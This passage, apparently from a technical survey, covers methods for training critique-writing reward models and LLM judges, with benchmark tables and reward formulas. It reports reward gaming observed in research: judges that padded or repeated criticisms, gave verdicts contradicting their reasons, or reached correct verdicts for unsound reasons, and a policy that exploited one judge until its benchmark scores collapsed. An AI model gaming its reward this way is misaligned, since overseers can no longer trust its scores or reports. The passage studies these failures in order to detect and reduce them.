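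In the table, training on 10% of the pairs with critiques gave almost the same score as training on all of them without critiques. By this second estimate, critiques reduced the number of pairs needed by a factor of about 10. With all the pairs, adding critiques raised the score by less than a point. Most of the gain at 10% came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 73.6% to 89.1%, and very little came from reasoning. The benefit for reasoning that Ye and colleagues found may therefore depend on the starting model. Even 10% of such a collection is probably thousands of pairs, so these results don't show how much critiques would help with only a few hundred.

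### Is this just distillation?

If GPT-4 Turbo writes the critiques, the reward model may just be relying on GPT-4 Turbo's judgment. Ye and colleagues tested this by having Command R+ score responses directly from 0 to 10. On reasoning problems, it scored the better response higher in only 7% of pairs, or 37% if it wrote a critique first. A reward model given Command R+'s critiques ranked 81% of pairs correctly. Ye and colleagues concluded that critiques do more than transfer knowledge from one model to another.

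The comparison is weaker than it looks because many of Command R+'s errors were ties, in which it gave both responses the same score. It may well have picked the better response if asked to choose, which would have been a fairer test. Still, the result shows that two critiques can differ in useful ways even when the critic's scores are identical, and that a reward model trained on human labels can learn to use those differences.

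Critic-RM is a better test because no stronger model writes any of the critiques. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose the better response in 84.0% of RewardBench pairs with prompting alone, and scored 83.6% when trained as an ordinary scalar reward model on 30% of the data. The prompted model had the advantage of seeing both responses at once, but standard training still seems to have left much of the model's existing ability to judge responses unused. Training the model on its own critiques with only 10% of the data raised the score to nearly 88%.

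The objection therefore explains much of the 40-to-1 estimate, which depended heavily on the critic's quality, but not all of the benefit of critiques. Self-written critiques still have a hidden cost, because Llama's developer had already paid for the training that taught the model to judge.

Training on a stronger model's critiques can even be harmful if the reward model must rely on its own critiques in use. When Ankner and colleagues trained CLoud's scoring layer on critiques by a 405-billion-parameter model, it was much less accurate than a layer trained on CLoud's own critiques. In use, the layer had to read critiques unlike those it had learned from. *MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model for images and text whose scoring layer was trained on critiques based on human annotations rather than the model's own, to protect it from the model's poor early attempts. Nobody seems to have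 compared the two choices on the same data.

### Fluent but wrong critiques

A reward model trained on mostly accurate critiques learns to rely on them, so a confident mistake in a critique can push the score the wrong way. Yu and colleagues give an example from RewardBench in which the task is to describe a time when the writer had to make a difficult decision. The better response describes a choice about a late construction project, while the worse one describes fixing a software bug, which isn't a decision. CLoud's critique described the better response as shallow and the worse one as clear and specific, and didn't mention that the worse one answered a different question. CLoud then scored the better response 0.46 and the worse one 0.66.

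Such errors are hard to spot because every sentence in CLoud's critique sounds reasonable. Models also invent faults or dwell on trivial ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), on OpenAI's code-reviewing model CriticGPT, describes a way to reduce both. The model generates many candidate critiques, and a search selects the one with the highest sum of a reward model's score and an adjustable bonus for each problem the critique highlights.

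Critic-RM instead uses the human labels to filter the training examples. Suppose the scores in the model's ten critiques average 6.2 for the preferred response and 7.0 for the rejected one. Training on these critiques would teach the model to praise the rejected response, so the developer discards the pair. Critic-RM did worse without the filter, particularly on trick questions. On the example above, Critic-RM scored the better response 0.97 and the worse one 0.07.

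Even there, its critique was partly wrong. The critique correctly called the worse response off topic, but also faulted it for giving "a hypothetical or fictional account", which the better response also did. The filter checks only whether the scores favor the right response, so a critique with bad reasoning can pass. A critic that scored at random would pass about half the time. The filter also can't be used after training, because new responses have no labels.

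The filter has a larger drawback for a developer whose expert has unusual judgments, because it discards the pairs on which the expert and the model disagree. Some of these are labeling mistakes, and removing them improved the plain scalar model too. But if the model agrees with the expert on only 60% of 500 pairs, the filter discards 200 labels, including most of those that could have taught the model something new.

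Critiques seem to make reward models less dependent on superficial cues. In RewardBench's math problems, most of the correct solutions come from people and the incorrect ones from GPT-4, and the two present their final answers differently. When Yu and colleagues gave both sets of solutions the same format in the 2025 conference version of the paper, the scalar model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while Critic-RM's fell by less than one percentage point.

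### From filtering critiques to rewarding them

Later work also had the judge write a critique before its verdict, but used the bad critiques for training instead of discarding them. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called EvalPlanner, which writes a plan for the evaluation, carries it out and names the better response, without a separate scoring layer. Like Yu and colleagues, they started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used the known answer to sort good reasoning from bad. In a test with 2,500 math questions, training the judge to give only a verdict raised its RewardBench score from 84.0 to 86.2. It scored 86.8 after training to imitate reasoning that led to the right verdict, and 90.5 after DPO training to prefer that reasoning over reasoning that led to the wrong verdict.

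Trained on about 22,000 pairs with no human preference labels, EvalPlanner scored 93.9, ahead of Critic-RM's best score of 91.0. Saha and colleagues could do without those labels only because they knew which response in each pair was worse. It either answered a deliberately altered version of the question or reached the wrong answer to a math problem. Methods like these can't produce an expert's view of which research proposal is more promising. On JudgeBench, a set of harder pairs, the same training raised accuracy only from 50.3% to 50.9%.

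Later work also uses agreement with a known answer as a reward. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains a model to solve problems and critique each of its own steps, and rewards it when its final critique correctly identifies whether the answer is right. Like Critic-RM's filter, this reward doesn't check the critique's reasons. Two methods from 2026 evaluate the critiques themselves. *ReflectRM* (2026) has a judge compare two critiques of the same responses and choose the more accurate and better reasoned one. *ConsistRM* (2026) rewards the critiques that most resemble the model's other critiques of the same input. This needs no labels, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Correcting such mistakes requires feedback from outside the model, and *EnGRICH* (2026) uses critiques written by people.

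## Critiques written by people

Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts has the same weakness as Critic-RM's filter, because a guess between two responses is right half the time. This is rarely a problem in mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the reasoning behind correct answers in both kinds of task. The reasoning in math solutions was almost always sound, but when judges picked the better of two responses, their critiques often missed the main arguments that people had given for the same choice. This happened in 26% of correct verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% by a specialized judge with 7 billion parameters.

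A critique written by a person shows which faults decided their choice between two responses, so a developer can use it to train the judge's reasoning as well as its verdict. But few preference pairs come with a critique. The methods below differ mainly in how they compare the judge's reasons with the person's and how they handle pairs that have only a label.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

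*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for short ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Human experts preferred response B, although it left out an idea the user had asked for, because response A never named the product, used hashtags and ran past 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The critique by o3 included three of the experts' four points, while the one by o3-mini included none. Instead, o3-mini praised B's emojis and clear labels, and credited B with respecting the limit because B had a heading to that effect. Across the whole test set, the two models chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini gave only about half as many of the experts' reasons as o3 did.

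Training on verdicts alone can make this worse. In the same study, a judge gave 25% of the human reasons before training and 21% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts. When the reward also depended on the human reasons, the trained judge gave 37%. Verdict-only training also raised the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. The two trained judges earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference in their reasons.

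In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-14B. Verdict-only training raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share barely changed in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the increase isn't inevitable.

Bad reasons matter because a policy can learn to exploit them. Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy was within a point of each other's on three benchmarks. On one of them, HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. They then trained the same policy against each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's benchmark scores kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

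Across all the judges Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated only weakly (0.37) with the later quality of the policy. The share of pairs for which a judge gave both a correct verdict and sound reasons correlated at 0.95. RRM-32B probably accounts for most of that difference. Among the six judges built on Qwen3, the correlations calculated from the published scores are about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for correct verdicts with sound reasons. The second measure still seems to predict policy quality better than accuracy does, but six judges are too few to show by how much.

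### The HelpSteer3 critiques

Most of the human critiques in this research come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair of responses on a six-point scale and justify the choice in one or two sentences. Over 6,400 annotators took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the internet but not use language models. For each pair, the team kept the three ratings that agreed best and discarded the pair if even those three differed widely. That left 40,476 pairs, and therefore about 120,000 short justifications.

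Writing such a critique takes little work compared with making the judgment behind it, since the annotator has already read both responses and only has to write 10 to 50 more words. Giving reasons may also make people label more carefully. But the filtering favors opinions that several qualified people share. HelpSteer3 is therefore good for teaching a judge what competent readers usually notice, and a poor test of whether a judge can learn one expert's unusual standard.

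### Rewarding the judge for giving the same reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes RM-NLHF, a method that rewards a judge when its critique resembles the human one. Wang and colleagues first checked that this works better than asking a language model whether a critique is good. They labeled 49 critiques by hand. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their labels 73% of the time and the smaller GPT-5 mini 49%. When the same models instead compared the main arguments with those in the human critique, agreement rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is tiny, but the gap is large and makes sense, because it is much easier to check whether two critiques make the same point than whether the point is right.

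The F1 score measures resemblance by combining precision (the share of the judge's arguments that the person also made) and recall (the share of the person's arguments that the judge found). Suppose the person made two main arguments and the judge finds both. The judge scores 0.8 if it makes three arguments in total, but 0.4 if it makes eight. A judge that reaches the correct verdict earns a reward, plus a bonus if its F1 score is above 0.5. A wrong verdict earns nothing.

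The judge still over-optimized its own reward, just as a model trained against a judge can. When the reward was recall alone, the judge learned to list many criticisms, since one of them was bound to match. With F1, it learned during long training runs to repeat the same criticism, and the team had to tell the comparing model to check for repetition first.

For pairs without a human critique, RM-NLHF uses a second model, MetaRM. It is a copy of the judge that outputs a number, and it learns to predict the reward a critique would have earned if compared with a human one. At each training step, MetaRM first learns from the judge's latest critiques of pairs that have human critiques, then scores the judge's critiques of the remaining pairs. A MetaRM that stopped learning before the judge's training began became less accurate as the judge's writing changed.

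In one test, only half the HelpSteer3 pairs kept their critiques. A 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 53.5 on seven benchmarks when it was rewarded for the verdict alone on the other half, 54.9 with a fixed MetaRM, and 55.5 with a MetaRM that kept learning. Rewarding the verdict alone on that half was even worse than ignoring the critiques, apparently because the judge was then rewarded for different things on the two halves. A developer who has critiques for only some pairs therefore shouldn't just add the bonus to those pairs.

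The main experiment used 164,062 pairs, of which 36,255 had human critiques. The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4 across seven benchmarks with the extra reward and 61.6 without it, a modest gain for so many critiques. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8, which doesn't match its individual scores.)

The method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which later work calls RC-GRPO, checks the human reasons one at a time. GPT-5 splits each human critique into separate points and drops the vague ones. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance, and a language model matches the two lists one to one, so a single sweeping reason can't count for several. The reward is the average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come first. If the person made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is

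(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

If the judge's first two reasons both match, the score is 0.50. Wang and colleagues multiply this score by 1 if the verdict is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. A lucky guess earns most of the reward under RM-NLHF, but here it earns nothing unless at least one reason matches. The verdict has to stay in the formula because a judge rewarded only for its reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

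A 14-billion-parameter judge trained with RC-GRPO averaged 82.9 on two benchmarks, compared with 76.8 after verdict-only training on the same data. A policy trained against the 30-billion-parameter version scored 69.1 on creative writing, compared with 62.0 for one trained against a verdict-only judge. The better reasoning carried over only partly to new material. On creative-writing pairs with different annotators, the judge gave 25% of the human reasons, compared with 24% before training and 17% after verdict-only training, so RC-GRPO mostly prevented a decline.

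RC-GRPO needs a human critique for every pair. R-Align avoids this by having Gemini 3 Pro write most of the reference reasons. For pairs with only a label, Gemini is given the winning response and generates an explanation of why it won. The judge earns a reward only if its verdict is correct and another model finds that its reasons cover the deciding points. With this reward, Qwen3-14B's share of unsound reasons on HelpSteer3 was 29.2%, compared with 46.9% after verdict-only training. The policy trained against the R-Align judge averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained against the verdict-only judge.

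This shortcut is weak because a label shows only which response the expert preferred, so Gemini has to infer why. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a pair can have several valid explanations, but argue that the problem is mostly theoretical because the strongest models' reasons tend to match the reference reasons. That match mainly shows that strong models give similar reasons to Gemini's. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons that Wang and colleagues extracted for RC-GRPO. Gemini's inferences are probably wrong more often when the expert was hired for unusual judgment.

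### Turning critiques into key points

RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO both reduce a human critique to a single number. *EnGRICH* keeps the critique's points separate, so the training signal can also include which ones the judge missed. It adds a rubric generator and a verifier to the judge, and all three are versions of the same base model.

1. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a reference rubric, a short list of key points. Each point is a claim that can be checked, for example that response B multiplies two numbers wrongly.
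2. The rubric generator learns by SFT to write such lists. It reads only the prompt and the two responses, so it can also write rubrics for pairs that have no human critique.
3. The verifier learns to compare a critique with a rubric and give each key point one of three labels. Qwen3.7-Max provides the labels it learns from.
4. The judge writes eight critiques of each training pair, each ending in a verdict. The rubric generator writes a rubric, the verifier labels the critiques, and GRPO reinforces the better ones.

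The three labels are *match*, *missing* and *incorrect*. If the key point is that response B multiplies wrongly, a critique that points out the error is a match. A critique that only calls B less detailed leaves the point missing, and one that praises B's arithmetic is incorrect. With m matches, u missing points and e incorrect ones, the critique's score is

score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose a rubric has five key points, and a critique covers three, omits one and gets one wrong. Its score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. Omitting the wrong point instead would have raised the score to 6/8 = 0.75, so an error lowers the score more than an omission does. The formula ignores anything outside the rubric, so inventing a fault the rubric doesn't mention carries no penalty. The trained judge's critiques were still about as long as those from other methods, even though this gap could encourage padding.

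The reward is 1 plus half the score when the verdict is correct, 0 when it is wrong, and −1 when the output doesn't follow the required format. The critique above would get 1.33 with the right verdict and 0 with the wrong one. The score therefore only ranks critiques that reached the correct verdict. This matters most on easy pairs, where all eight verdicts may be correct. Verdict-only GRPO then gives every critique an advantage of zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair, whereas EnGRICH still reinforces the better critiques.

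Verdict-only GRPO also learns nothing when all eight verdicts are wrong. In that case, EnGRICH picks one of the failed critiques at random and asks the judge to revise it, showing it the rubric and the verifier's labels but not the correct verdict. If the revised verdict is correct, the revision replaces the original; otherwise the group stays unchanged. For example, if a successful revision scores 0.67, the eight rewards become 1.33 and seven zeros. Their average is 0.17, so the revision has an advantage of +1.17 and the others −0.17. Training then makes the judge more likely to write the revision from the prompt and responses alone.

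A successful revision is weaker evidence than it looks. There are only two possible verdicts and all eight attempts were wrong, so a judge that changes its verdict for any reason will be right.

The rubric generator also keeps learning during the judge's training. It writes several rubrics for each pair, and the verifier scores the same eight critiques under each. A rubric gets a higher reward if critiques with the correct verdict score higher under it than critiques with the wrong one. On pairs with a human critique, the rubric must also rank critiques with equally correct verdicts in the same order as the reference rubric. Without this requirement, the generator would learn from preferences alone, as in some other rubric methods. Once training ends, the developer can discard the generator and verifier and use the judge alone.

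### What the critiques added

EnGRICH's developers used 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 came from HelpSteer3 with human critiques and 48,000 had only labels. They trained two models by several methods and averaged the scores across seven benchmarks.

| Training method | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| SFT on the human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
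| Verdict-only GRPO | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the human critiques lowered Qwen3-4B's score on RewardBench 2 from 52.3 to 46.2, although the larger Gemma model improved. One likely reason is that the critiques are short. An annotator who writes two sentences leaves out most of their reasoning, and a small model that imitates those sentences learns to leave it out too. Every method that used the critiques to reward the judge's own writing did better than SFT on the same critiques.

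RC-GRPO may be the most interesting row for anyone short of labels, because it matched verdict-only training on Qwen3-4B with a fifth of the pairs. That could mean a pair with a critique is about as useful as five without one. But the 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs it used may simply be better than the rest of the data, and the developers didn't run verdict-only training on those pairs alone to check.

EnGRICH beat verdict-only training by about 3 points on both models. To see how much the gain depended on the human critiques, its developers repeated the training with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 of them, keeping all 60,000 labels each time. Benchmark scores, the quality of the judge's critiques and rubric accuracy all improved with more human critiques, and the improvement was already visible at 3,000. The verifier hardly needed the human critiques, and the developers suggest that the untrained base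 model might be used in its place.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the resulting averages over the same seven benchmarks.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| No guided revision | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| No reward for the critique's score | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| Critique scores and revision only on the 12,000 critiqued pairs | 67.2 | 67.4 |
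| Rubric generator stops learning after SFT | 66.2 | 66.7 |

In the last row, a rubric generator that had learned only from the human critiques did barely better than verdict-only training on Qwen3-4B and slightly worse on Gemma. The critiques gave the generator a better starting point, but most of EnGRICH's advantage appeared only after the generator also learned from the judge's attempts, a step that relied on the labels of all 60,000 pairs.

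This makes EnGRICH less useful to a developer with little feedback of any kind. It gets more from a large set of labels by adding critiques to a small part of it. It hasn't been shown to work with only a few hundred critiques and no other labels, and the smallest number of critiques tested above zero was 3,000. Writing that many would take an expert 250 hours, even at five minutes each. A developer could take the other 57,000 labels from public datasets, as EnGRICH's developers did, but only if the expert's preferences broadly match most people's.

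Some of the gain may also come from distillation. Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than either judge, wrote the reference rubrics and the verifier's training labels. It worked from human critiques, but turning two sentences into a precise list of claims leaves room for its own judgment. A fair test would have Qwen3.7-Max write rubrics for the same 12,000 pairs without seeing the critiques, then compare the resulting judges. The test with no human critiques doesn't separate the effect of the critiques from that of distillation, because it also removed Qwen3.7-Max's rubrics.

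The evidence that the critiques themselves improved also depends on language models. GPT-5.5 compared the judges' critiques with the human ones. By its count, 28% of the trained Qwen3-4B judge's correct verdicts still had critiques that missed the person's main arguments, compared with 34% without the reward for the critique's score. For Gemma, the figures were 17% and 26%. Another check, which doesn't rely on matching the human text, had other models revise answers using each judge's critiques. EnGRICH's critiques led to larger improvements than those of the other methods. An answer key or tests can grade the revised math and code answers, so the result there doesn't depend on a language model's opinion.

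The developers also trained a small policy against each judge for 100 steps. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the policy scored 84.8 before training, 83.7 after training with the verdict-only judge, and 87.1 after training with the EnGRICH judge. On creative writing, its score rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the verdict-only judge and to 21.4 with the EnGRICH judge. However, 100 steps may be too few for over-optimization to appear. EnGRICH's human critiques all describe responses that other models wrote before training began, whereas Ye and Benton collected feedback as the policy changed.

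## Fine-tuning a judge on graded examples

Most graded datasets give each example a score or verdict but no human critique to explain it. Developers can still use them to turn a language model into a judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the standard methods use the labels. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a teacher model grades the examples, and the judge learns to reproduce the gradings that agree with the labels. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own gradings and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label, so it needs no teacher. Many recent judges go through a short round of SFT and then a longer round of reinforcement learning.

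### Copying a teacher's grading

The first well-known SFT judges, JudgeLM and Prometheus, date from 2023. GPT-4 was then the usual judge, but researchers had to pay OpenAI for each judgment and couldn't inspect the model. JudgeLM and Prometheus each collected about 100,000 gradings from GPT-4 and trained open models to imitate them. JudgeLM graded pairs of responses, while Prometheus scored one response at a time against written criteria.

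*R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a judge on at most 14,000 examples. The input in each example contains a task description, the prompt, one or two responses, and a rubric. The target contains the reasoning, a short justification, and the score, which can be a number from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses, or true or false. For example, the input might contain a news article, a summary of it, and a rubric that gives 5 if the article supports every claim in the summary and 1 if it contradicts the main claim. The target would contain a check of each claim, a short note that the summary gets a date wrong, and a score of 4.

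The researchers built these examples in six steps:

1. They pooled more than a million examples from 45 public sources, covering chat, math, code, summaries and fact-checking.
2. They grouped the examples by topic and sampled 20,000. A quarter of each group's sample came from the middle of the group, and the rest were examples unlike those already chosen.
3. They added a rubric to each example that lacked one, using templates or a small OpenAI model.
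4. DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, graded each example without seeing the label. Another model shortened the longest pieces of reasoning.
5. They kept the 13,772 examples on which DeepSeek-R1's score matched the label.
6. For a smaller set, they removed every example that the untrained Qwen3-4B graded correctly five times out of five without reasoning. This left 3,949.

Five annotators checked about 90 of the reasoning texts and rated them 2.9 out of 3 for factual correctness. But like Critic-RM's filter, step 5 removes examples on which the model and the label disagree. Based on the published proportions, it kept about 96% of the examples from one math dataset but only about 40% of those from UltraFeedback, which covers general chat. This is partly because matching an exact score out of 5 is harder than picking the better of two math solutions, but the filter still removes the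 most examples where quality is a matter of opinion.

Anugraha and colleagues trained some judges by adjusting all the weights and others by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts trained. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of biomedical judges, used rank 16 and ran its SFT on a single GPU.

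These are the R3 judges' scores on RM-Bench, the benchmark that controls for style.

| Base model | 4,000 examples, LoRA | 4,000 examples, all weights | 14,000 examples, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1 | 81.6 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.9 | 84.0 | 83.8 |

More than tripling the data made almost no difference. Neither did adjusting all the weights instead of using LoRA, except that the smallest model scored 3 points lower on RewardBench with LoRA. The choice of base model mattered more. This suggests that the Qwen3 models could already reason at length, and the examples mainly taught them to apply that reasoning to grading. The main results don't include the untrained Qwen3 models, so they don't show how much the training helped.

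### What the reasoning adds

SFT lowers the sum of −log P(word) over the words of the target, where P(word) is the probability the judge gives to that word. If the target is only a one-word verdict, the sum has one term, and the judge has to infer the reason for the label. Including 500 words of reasoning adds about 500 terms, many of which concern what to check and what counts as a fault. The judge also learns to write such reasoning before its verdict, so it can take more steps to reach an answer.

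In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training on verdicts alone with training on both reasoning and verdicts. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model each way on the same set of about 9,000 pairs and averaged its scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. The average was 76.6 with verdicts alone and 79.2 with reasoning added. Verdict-only training on all of their roughly 73,000 pairs, about eight times as many, reached only 77.4. Most of the advantage from reasoning came from RMB, though, and on RewardBench the two models trained on the small set scored almost the same (89.0 and 88.8).

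The quality of the reasoning matters a lot. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on two larger preference datasets, with and without reasoning written by their own small models. Adding the reasoning changed the RewardBench score by +20, +3, 0 and −4 points in the four comparisons. When they trained on a small curated set instead, reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 worked much better than reasoning by DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. Training a small judge to copy the short human critiques in HelpSteer3 had also made it worse.

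A weakness of SFT is that it mostly trains the judge to write like its teacher, because the verdict is only one of the hundreds of words that count toward the loss. A judgment that sounds like the teacher's but reaches the wrong verdict still has a low loss on nearly every word.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning rewards the judge only for reaching the correct verdict, as in the verdict-only GRPO used as a baseline for the methods with human critiques. It needs only a label for each pair and doesn't constrain the reasoning the judge learns to use.

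Chen and colleagues sampled seven judgments per pair and gave each a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. A judgment's advantage is its reward minus the average for the pair, divided by the standard deviation. If five of the seven are correct, the average reward is 0.43, so each correct judgment has an advantage of +0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +2.45, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. Developers often remove the easiest pairs beforehand, because when all the verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

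*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls fine-tuning on graded examples the dominant way to train judges, and points out that it gives every word in a judgment the same credit. For example, a judge that considers four criteria, three of them irrelevant, and then picks the right response is rewarded for all four.

**Think-J.** Huang, He and colleagues tried to find out how little SFT a judge needs before reinforcement learning. They took 10,000 pairs from a curated Skywork dataset and kept the 1,496 that the untrained model misjudged at least once in three attempts. Removing near-duplicates left 870, and an accuracy check left 707. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for these examples, and SFT on them raised Llama-3-8B's RewardBench score from 68.8 to 76.5 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 77.4 to 80.0.

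They then continued with HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences, for a total of 9,832 examples, and compared two forms of reinforcement learning. The offline form uses a second model, trained on the same 707 examples, to write an argument for a given verdict. This model writes an argument for the wrong verdict when the judge is right, and for the right verdict when the judge is wrong. Pairing its argument with the judge's own reasoning gives one good and one bad piece of reasoning, and the judge trains on these pairs with DPO combined with SFT. The online form is GRPO, with a reward for the correct verdict and a penalty for breaking the required format.

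| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| SFT on 707 examples | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Then offline learning | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Then online learning | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| Scalar model on the same preference data | 83.9 | 77.3 |

Online learning worked slightly better and is simpler to run, since it doesn't need the second model. The scalar model in the last row almost matched the judge when both started from Llama, so reasoning isn't always worth the extra computation. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Think-J raised the RewardBench score from 86.5 to 90.5 and the RM-Bench score from 68.3 to 79.8.

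Huang, He and colleagues also report that Think-J is less affected by bad labels than the scalar model. They divided another dataset into four groups by label quality and trained both models on each. When trained on the worst labels, the scalar model scored below chance, while Think-J stayed fairly stable. However, they measured quality by how strongly a separate reward model agreed with each label. Many labels from an expert with unusual views would therefore be rated low quality, and a judge that is less affected by such labels would learn less of what the expert thinks.

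**RM-R1** (Chen et al.) used more data at both stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning for about 8,700 pairs and reached the wrong verdict on roughly a quarter of them. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the failed reasoning and the correct verdict for those pairs and asked it for a corrected version. This kept the hard cases, but o3 may have invented reasons for verdicts it wouldn't have chosen. The researchers then trained the judge on another 64,000 pairs with GRPO.

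The RM-R1 judge first classifies the prompt as either a reasoning task, such as math or code, or ordinary chat. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and compares the responses with its solution. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric, explains the weights, and applies the rubric. The researchers added these elements to the 32-billion-parameter model one at a time and measured the effect on RewardBench.

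| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 89.5 |
| With rubrics | 90.1 |
| With rubrics and separate treatment of chat and reasoning | 90.8 |
| With SFT on 8,700 examples beforehand (the full RM-R1) | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the gain on this benchmark, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient alone. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand added only 0.6 points but made training steadier. Without it, the reward of a 14-billion-parameter judge dropped sharply near the end of training.

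The RM-R1 paper argues that SFT also improves the reasons a judge gives, and uses an example in which a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge trained without SFT preferred response A because it was well organized and comprehensive. RM-R1 gave accuracy the highest weight and chose response B, which was labeled as the better answer, partly because A listed symptoms, such as vision loss, that RM-R1 called untypical. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss. RM-R1's rubric was better, but one of its main reasons for choosing B was doubtful, and a reward that depends only on the verdict can't correct that.

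### DeepSeek-GRM and combining several judgments

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM, a judge based on Gemma-2-27B, to write its own principles for each prompt, critique each response against them, and score it from 1 to 10. An early experiment showed why the judge needed training to write good principles. On hard chat questions, GPT-4o was correct 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. Its accuracy rose to 77.8% when it was given only the principles that had led to correct scores, and the untrained Gemma model rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. The researchers used the correct answers to choose these principles, so the gains indicate how much good principles could help, but a judge may not achieve them on new questions.

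For the SFT stage, an earlier DeepSeek model graded each training example three times. Liu and colleagues discarded the wrong gradings, along with any example that the model got right all three times. For some examples they also put the correct answer in the prompt. This produced more usable gradings, but the model sometimes skipped the analysis and just justified the answer. They then trained the judge with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if it gave the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise. They used a fairly strong penalty to keep the judge close to its starting point, because the judge tended to collapse on some types of question when the penalty was weak.

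DeepSeek-GRM can improve further without more training by judging the same responses several times and adding up the scores. Suppose three runs give response A scores of 7, 6 and 8, and response B scores of 7, 7 and 6. One run is a tie, one favors B and one favors A, so a vote would be tied, but the totals of 21 and 20 slightly favor A. Each run writes new principles, so the total also reflects a wider range of principles than a single run. A separate scalar model, trained to recognize judgments that reach the right answer, can discard the worse half of the judgments before the scores are added.

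| Version | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| General training only | 66.1 |
| After SFT on gradings | 68.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.9 |
| Sum of 32 judgments | 71.0 |
| Sum of the best 16 of 32 | 72.8 |

Reinforcement learning and repeated judging seem to work better together. With the random sampling that repeated judging requires, reinforcement learning barely improved single judgments (from 67.8 to 67.9). But summing eight judgments added 2.7 points for the fully trained judge and only 1.5 for the judge trained only with SFT.

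The extra accuracy takes a lot of compute during policy training, where judging 100,000 outputs 32 times each would require 3.2 million judgments. DeepSeek-GRM also scored lower than a scalar model trained on compatible data when responses had a checkable right answer (59.8% against 66.7%). Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs stronger reasoning to examine such answers properly.

### Solving a problem but misjudging the answers

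Stronger reasoning isn't enough if the judge doesn't use it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, measured how often judges pick the wrong response to problems they can solve themselves. They call this the solve-to-judge gap:

gap = P(wrong verdict, given that the judge can solve the problem)

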